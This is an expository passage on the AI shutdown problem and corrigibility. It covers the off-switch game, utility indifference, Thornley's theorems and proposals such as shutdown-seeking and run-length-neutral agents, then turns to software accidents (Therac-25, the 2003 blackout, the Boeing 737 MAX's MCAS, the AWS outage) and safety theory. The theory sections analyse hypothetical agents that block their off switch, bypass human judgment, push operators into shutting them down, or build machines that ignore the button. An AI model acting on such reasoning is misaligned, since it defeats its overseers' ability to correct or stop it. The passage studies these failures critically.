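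Engineers can also avoid prediction by checking each action when the program attempts it. A bank that refuses every transfer above $1,000 does not need to know whether a program will request one. But such a limit, like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, stops only what somebody thought to forbid, so a hundred transfers of $999 would pass.

Turing's, Cohen's and Alfonseca's results rule out a perfect checker for all possible programs, but they do not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The search for "busy beavers", an example Alfonseca and colleagues give, has since illustrated this. Busy beavers are the programs of a given size that run longest before stopping, and no general method can find them all. The best five-state program known in 2016 ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration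 settled all the remaining five-state cases and proved that the record could not be beaten.

### What a proof about a real program covers

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. A well-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of seL4's C code matched a mathematical specification. The work took about 20 person-years, and a computer checked every step. The proof implies that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, so the team had answered the halting question for this program.

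The original proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The hardware remained a substantial assumption. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let a program infer secret data from how long a processor took to do things. The proof also cannot establish that the specification is what people want, or that the programs running on top of the kernel work well.

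Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and so cannot help with superintelligence. One of their reasons is that a superintelligent machine would be written in a general-purpose programming language. But the seL4 kernel is written in C, which is a general-purpose language, and its developers were able to verify it because they designed the kernel and the proof together. A better reason is that a superintelligent machine would take the state of the whole world as its input. Nobody has a mathematical specification of "does not harm people" to check a program against.

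Developers could still verify the container instead of the program inside it. seL4 can keep an AI agent's memory separate from a reactor's controls whatever the agent computes, as long as the assumptions about hardware and configuration are true. The separation fails if an operator gives the agent access to the controls, or if the agent persuades somebody to do so.

### The off-switch game

Prediction matters less if people can switch a machine off when it starts to go wrong. But as Omohundro argued, a machine that maximises expected value may have reason to stop them from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain what people want in *The Off-Switch Game*.

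The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose that the robot is considering a non-refundable flight for her. There is a 90% chance that she wants it, which would make it worth +10, and a 10% chance that she has other plans, which would make it worth −20. If she always judges correctly, the robot's choices are worth:

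- Act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does best to wait, because she will stop it exactly when the flight is a mistake. Her decision gives it information worth 9 − 7 = 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

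People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the flight is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

Acting at once is still worth 7, so the robot prefers to bypass her when *e* is greater than 2/11, or about 18%. Refusing good flights loses 9*e* and approving bad ones loses only 2*e*, so the robot would bypass her mainly because she was too cautious.

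When the robot is less certain what she wants, waiting remains its best choice at higher rates of human error. If the chance that she wants the flight is only 60%, acting at once is worth −2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*. Waiting is therefore best until her error rate reaches about 43%.

A robot that is certain of the value has nothing to learn from her. If it is sure that the flight is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so any chance of error is a reason to bypass her. If it is sure that the flight is worth −20, it should switch itself off without asking. A robot that is wrongly certain that the flight is worthwhile is dangerous because it would bypass the switch when she needs to use it.

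Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of their formula, she refuses the good flight 12% of the time and approves the bad one 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, and the robot still defers to her. If those error rates rise to 27% and 12%, waiting is worth about 6.3 and the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this model of human error typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

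Deferring to the human is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose anything useful to propose. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence, but that level of uncertainty may not be enough to make it defer.

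The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch, read her calendar and then decide, it might get the full 9 without the risk of her making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the robot's deference depends on its other sources of information as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

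Uncertainty does not help if the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its designers had fixed the mistaken objective in advance and left it uncertain only about the facts.

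### Paying a machine to obey

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off, and does not deceive them. They studied a simple case called the shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise do its job well. It should also ensure that any machines it builds shut down when the button is pressed.

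The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose that the agent's work is worth 100 to it if nobody presses the button, and that there is a 50% chance that the operator will. By giving up 5 units of work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% by blocking the button, or raise it to 90% by getting someone to press it. Its expected totals are then:

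| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause the pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

If the reward for being shut down is 60, the agent blocks the button because it would rather keep working. If the reward is 150, it tries to get shut down. This can be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make its operators press it. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward is close to the value of its work, and that value changes. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 1,000 from its work, a reward of 100 is far too small.

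Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, adjusts the reward automatically. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown reward plus a correction

*f* = E[value of work | not pressed] − E[shutdown reward | pressed]

where E means the expected value, given what the agent has already done. The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the second cancels what it expected to gain from shutting down. Its expected total is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down when told to, and will not pay any cost, however small, merely to change the chance that someone presses the button.

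The agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort, so the agent won't do it. If it builds machines that ignore the button, its expected shutdown reward falls, but the correction rises to offset the loss. The agent itself would obey the button, but its machines would keep running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and everything it has created have shut down.

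A second failure occurs because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads. Because the agent considers only the cases where the button stays unpressed, it calculates that this plan is worth 10 and builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and they warn that a more capable agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever it lost.

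They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second failure, but they saw the first as central to the technique. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent halfway through putting up a building, since stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

### Thornley's theorems and an objection

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, so a different kind of agent might avoid the problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. The first shows that an agent that chooses consistently will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers that. The second suggests that agents able to distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these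 preferences.

According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. An agent that values each year at 90% of the year before would give up to about 35 today to secure a benefit of 100 in ten years, while at 50% it would give up only about 0.1. But an agent that impatient would also be useless for any long project.

Each theorem depends on conditions, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley hopes engineers can train agents that violate one of them. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. When Thornley first reviewed the conditions, he found none that engineers could violate in a way that would clearly make an agent safer and keep it useful.

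In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem omits the operator's request to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, and an artificial agent might similarly want to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that an agent's work is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −10,000, and the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Continuing is then worth about 90. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −405 and the agent should shut down.

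This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it needs the same assumptions, that the agent counts the catastrophe as bad and believes the operator knows something it does not. Thorstad argues that people who predict disaster have to show that these assumptions would fail, because an agent that does not always do what people want might still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He is right that Thornley's theorems do not show that an agent would ignore such a warning. That does not matter, however, if the aim is to design a system that would shut down even when its objective was wrong.

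Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They considered a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go on to other states, including some to which it can keep returning. For every objective that favours shutting down, they could swap two rewards to construct another that favours continuing. If training makes all these objectives equally likely, and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the probability of shutdown approaches zero as more states to which it can keep returning are added. But Thorstad points out that training partly determines how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either.

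### Recent proposals

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest giving an AI system shutdown as its ultimate goal and letting it reach that goal only by doing useful work. If it became capable of escaping its operators' control, it would use this ability to switch itself off, which would reveal the ability. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such a system could threaten or harm people to make them shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the scheme protects people only if developers respond to the shutdown by building nothing stronger, which no engineer can guarantee.

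Thornley's 2025 proposal is to train agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. They would still have preferences between runs of the same length, so they would work well for as long as they were on. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference. Somebody who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take the one that comes with an extra penny, but somebody with a preferential gap between two careers will not usually choose one because it pays a pound more. Similarly, slightly better prospects in a longer run would not give an agent with this gap a reason to resist shutdown.

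In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on agents that collect coins in a simple grid world, where pressing a button makes the run longer. They reduced the reward for run lengths that an agent had already chosen often, which taught it to vary them. They measured the result with the formula

neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each run length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half of the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. As Thorstad describes the results, the agents came close to the best possible neutrality and also collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

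Thorstad objects that more time is often valuable. If a short run can yield 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent collects an average of 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss. It could be reasonable for an agent with access to dangerous equipment, but competing developers may be unwilling to accept it, especially if they share Thorstad's doubts about the danger.

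In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon propose keeping the machine uncertain, as in the off-switch game, and allowing it to have incomplete preferences. They would also make obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than any task. Ordinary utilities are "Archimedean", which means that enough small gains can outweigh any large loss. With an infinite gap, no number of completed tasks could compensate for blocking the button. An older warning from Soares and colleagues seems to apply here. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

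All these designs require developers to give an agent particular preferences, but nobody can directly set the preferences of a system that learns them in training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks training may work in the developers' favour. *The Veto Variable* presents his argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training could make corrigibility stable, so that small departures would tend to correct themselves. Joe Carlsmith has examined the opposite possibility, that training produces systems that protect their own goals from change, and leaves the question open. No theorem yet shows which outcome to expect.

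## Accident investigations: when software faults took control from operators

Operators have also lost control to software that had no preferences, unlike the agents in these theorems, whose preferences lead them to resist their operators. Investigators have reconstructed several such accidents almost second by second. Four well-documented cases are the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, the North American blackout of 2003, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025.

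### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then evened out and weakened. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam struck the patient directly.

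On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL left many of these out of the new machine and relied on software instead. The software set the turntable, checked its position, and turned the beam on at the technician's command. One programmer had written it over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

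The software contained at least two dangerous faults. One was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two processes run. After a technician typed in a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If she changed "X-ray" to "electron" within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but another kept the beam settings for X-rays, even though the screen showed the corrected prescription.

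The other fault was in a counter that the program increased by one on every pass through the setup routine. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If a technician pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check and the machine delivered the full beam with the turntable out of position.

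In March 1986, a technician in Tyler, Texas, quickly corrected a radiation prescription and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a delivered dose of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The technician's instructors had given her the impression that an overdose was virtually impossible. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did. The video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that her patient had felt a shock and was getting up to find help.

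The operator could not have prevented the first dose, because it lasted less than a second. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another of her patients. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the malfunction, which took practice because it depended on typing fast. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them about the typing speed. The company told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts.

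Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Two patients in Tyler died of their injuries. The first may have received 25,000 rads, compared with a normal single dose of around 200. In Yakima, Washington, a man who already had terminal cancer died of complications, and another patient survived with scars and a minor disability. A woman in Georgia lost a breast and the use of an arm. A patient in Ontario died of her cancer, but the overdose would have left her needing a hip replacement if she had lived.

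The Therac-20's software contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25's. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in odd ways. The fault set up the beam wrongly, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on. AECL eventually added hardware protection to the Therac-25 as well.

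### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, used a computer system to collect measurements from its part of the grid and raise an alarm when a line failed or exceeded a limit. The system could also adjust the output of power stations automatically. Of these functions, the alarms mattered most on 14 August 2003, because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event.

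The journalist Kevin Poulsen reported in 2004 that GE Energy, which made the system, had traced the stall to a race condition. Two processes were supposed to take turns writing to the same data. A coding error let both write to it at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without this happening.

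New measurements piled up behind the stalled program, and the server running it failed. The system automatically moved the program to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The timeline shows how little of this reached the control room:

| Time | Event | Information in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | No warning that alarms had stopped |
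| 14:41 and 14:54 | Main and backup servers fail | Automatic pages go to IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | First major line fails after touching a tree | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it | Alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | Second line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Third line fails | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff about the alarm problem | Operators now know |
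| 16:05 | A fourth line fails, and the collapse spreads | Too late to contain it |

The operators may therefore have worked without alarms for 88 minutes before anyone there recognised the problem. A log entry mentions lost alarms at 14:14, but the Task Force could not tell whether an operator made it then or later. Other clues included screens that sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh, when they normally took no more than three, and strip-chart pens that drew flat lines. Neighbouring companies also telephoned about failed power lines, but one operator dismissed such a call because his own screen showed nothing wrong.

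The operators could still have acted. Most measurements kept arriving, so they could have checked them screen by screen if they had known they needed to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area. Once the operators realized they had to check the measurements themselves, they discussed restarting the whole computer system from scratch. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

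The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

How much of this should count against the software is debatable. The first three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the people and organisations that allowed the failure to matter. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but with working alarms FirstEnergy would have had an hour to respond after the first line failed, even with the same trees.

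### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that Boeing added MCAS so that the new plane would handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. At low speed, it could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, and then do so again.

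The weak point was the input. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The flight then went as follows:

1. As the plane left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The instruments on his side also showed a different speed and altitude from those on the first officer's side.
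2. MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted. When the pilots retracted them, it pushed the nose down in response to the false reading.
3. The captain pressed a switch on his control column to trim the nose back up, which interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again, because the reading was still too high.
5. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed upwards in shorter bursts, and within about a minute the plane dived into the sea.

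If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot moves it back 2.5 degrees each time, the plane stays level. If the pilot moves it back only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is four degrees out of position after four rounds, and the pilots may not be able to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

The cockpit had no light or message to show that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals. An alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most of the planes, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser by using a pair of cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport accident investigators,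 KNKT, the same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight. That crew used the switches and landed safely, but their entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody repaired the sensor.

Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would begin to correct an unwanted MCAS movement within about three seconds. In one sense the Lion Air captain met this standard many times, since he kept trimming back, but he did not identify the cause of the movements while he was also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings.

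The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more than the Lion Air crew, because Boeing had described the cut-out switches in a bulletin after the Lion Air crash. When a false sensor reading set off MCAS on 10 March 2019, they used the switches about 35 seconds later, according to the timings in Ethiopia's preliminary report. By then the nose was trimmed well down and the plane was flying very fast, so the air pressed on the stabiliser too hard for them to move it with the hand wheel. They apparently restored electric power so that the motor could help. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed six minutes after take-off.

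The crashes killed 346 people, 189 in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia. Investigators did not blame the software alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including failures in maintenance and in the crew's response. American investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report contained too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Boeing reduced the authority that MCAS had in 2018. The function now requires both sensors to agree, acts only once on a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column.

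### Amazon Web Services in October 2025

Many companies rent computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead of owning servers. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database, through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS has to change hundreds of thousands of DNS records as machines fail and new ones become available, so it automated the job with software that needs no human approval. A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them.

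AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition between two Enactors in northern Virginia, late in the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
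3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one. Its initial check was by then out of date.
4. The other Enactor deleted old lists, as it was supposed to do after finishing. One of them was the list now in use, so DynamoDB's main name no longer led to any machine.

After the deletion, the database still existed, but other systems could not locate it. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused.

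AWS's engineers saw failures from 11:48 pm and took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source. Some of their own tools depended on DynamoDB, and they had to repair these before they could restore the DNS records by hand at 2:25 am.

The database's recovery set off other outages. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, and it tried to reconnect to all of them when the database returned. There were so many servers that connection attempts expired before they could finish, then went back into the queue. The engineers had no procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines until the queue cleared. Later in the morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because new servers did not yet have network connections. The engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

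Most services had recovered by 2:20 pm, 14 and a half hours after the outage began. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was unavailable for hours. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. This account is the company's own; unlike the crashes and the blackout, the outage had no independent investigation. AWS describes the mechanism candidly but does not estimate what the outage cost customers.

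### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in.

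A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in the exam timetable can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

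Perrow also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. The AWS outage is a good example. AWS ran three Enactors so that work could continue if one failed, but the race condition could only occur with at least two running. The backup server in Ohio is a milder example, since the fault it was meant to protect against carried over to it.

Perrow's theory fits the Therac-25 less well. The beam acted faster than anyone could respond, but seven weeks passed between the first overdose and the second, and 19 months between the first and the last. AECL had plenty of time to investigate, but it blamed a switch for the Ontario accident and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima hospital asked about its first injured patient, the company replied that the machine could not have been responsible. Perrow's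 theory can explain a single accident of this kind, but explaining a series of them also requires explaining why the organisation did not learn from the earlier ones.

Perrow's categories are also difficult to measure. An analyst who knows that a system has failed will easily find complexity in it, and Perrow attributed several famous disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, to more ordinary failures. That leaves few clear cases for testing his theory.

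### High-reliability organisations

Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, because there is no time to discuss what to do, but a complex one needs people on the spot who can improvise. He did not believe an organisation could do both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations already did. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets about a minute apart. Orders follow rank in quiet periods, but when flying gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows the job best, and even the most junior sailor can halt a landing. The researchers attributed the ships' record to this flexibility, constant training, overlapping checks and rewards for people who report their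 own mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, although the absence of accidental explosions had seemed to support high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. A wrongly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them taking off. Sagan sided with Perrow. La Porte replied that his group had never promised freedom from accidents and had only described how some organisations have so few.

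The Berkeley group also chose organisations that were already doing well, so its studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. But two of those habits would have helped in the cases above. Even without finding the faulty line of code, FirstEnergy's IT staff could have told the control room that both servers were down, and AECL could have told hospitals about earlier injuries.

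A carrier crew can also see a tool lying on the deck, whereas software operators may find no trace of a race condition for three million hours.

### Leveson's control model

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks that Perrow and his critics both confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may be dangerous. In her control-loop model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), designers identify the limits that a system must stay within, and an accident occurs when the people and machines responsible for those limits fail to enforce them.

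One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement probably briefly triggered the sensors that detected landing. The software was supposed to shut down the engines when it received that signal, and did so about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all behaved more or less as their designers expected, but the interaction between them destroyed the spacecraft.

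STAMP comes with a method of looking for such problems in advance, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws the control loops and asks how each command could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed, as when FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms.
- It gives one that is dangerous in the circumstances, as when MCAS pushed down the nose of a plane that was not stalling.
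- It gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order, as when the delayed Enactor applied its old list.
- It ends a command too soon or continues it too long, as when a lift releases its brake before someone has stepped out.

The MCAS program had no coding error in the usual sense. The sensor was broken, and the program pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever the reading was too high, as Boeing had specified. Testing the program against its specification would therefore have found nothing wrong. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors, because most accidents involving computers come from faulty or missing requirements.

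The same analysis applies to companies and regulators, which also need feedback. In the 1980s, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. Regulators therefore relied mainly on AECL, the source of the problem, to tell them about it.

An analyst can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure to enforce some limit, so STAMP's success at explaining past cases proves little. Perrow's theory at least predicts which kinds of system will have accidents. But STPA is more useful to engineers because it gives them changes they can make without abandoning the technology.

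Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to systems that contain AI. They argue that older methods of hazard analysis look mainly for broken parts, and work best when the parts behave predictably and do not learn. An AI model may change its behaviour as its surroundings change, and it can appear in the diagram both as a controller that makes decisions and as a process that people try to control. A system could then become dangerous even if every model in it behaved as its developers trained it to. They demonstrate the method on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online conversations.

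The paper's analysis covers a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. It does not try to solve the problem of giving a machine the right objective. The paper leaves open whether the method would work for an AI more capable than people, since nobody can yet test it on one. The method is a way to find gaps in supervision, and the paper does not measure how many real accidents it would prevent.

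### From faults to frequency and takeover

The four cases support the first two premises of the takeover argument. Organisations gave software authority because it was faster, cheaper or more convenient, and competent people then could not work out in time what it was doing. MCAS also supports the third premise, that a machine's objective may differ from what people want. Boeing wanted to keep pilots away from a stall, but it designed MCAS to respond to a reading from one sensor.

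Accident investigations don't show how often software takes control from operators. Investigators study accidents that somebody has noticed, and usually only large ones, such as the trading loss that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in 2012. According to a US government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the Food and Drug Administration heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. The number of safe uses is often missing too. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident, but nobody recorded how many had come within a second or two of triggering the fault.

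After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it took to be several decades. The estimate, made about three months before the next crash, assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly.

The cases provide even less evidence about the fourth and fifth premises, which concern a machine that avoids interruption to achieve its objective. MCAS followed a five-second timer, though it may have felt like an opponent to the captain because it undid his correction every time. It would have followed the same timer if he had used the cut-out switches and then turned them back on. Once people knew what triggered these faults, simple measures such as tape over a key stopped them, whereas a system that planned ahead might look for another way to get the same result.

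More faults of this kind would not add up to a takeover either. If every power company, airline and hospital had its own software fault, there would be more accidents, but the faults would have unrelated effects and no system would benefit from them. The danger of combined failures, as Perrow described, is that they make each other harder to repair.

### What automation has done for safety

Accident reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevents. The best data come from aviation. In a 2024 study of airline safety worldwide, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding was 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. With about five billion boardings a year, roughly 14,000 passengers would die annually at the old rate and about 365 at the recent one.

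Automation is part of the reason flying has become safer. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried computers that compare the plane's position with a map of the terrain and warn pilots to climb, and crashes into hillsides by planes in working order have become much rarer. Other systems direct one aircraft to climb and the other to descend when two are on a collision course. But engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training have improved over the same period, and nobody can say exactly how many lives each has saved.

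Annual figures also vary a lot. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, which killed 244 people on board. In June 2025, a single Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 241 people on the plane.

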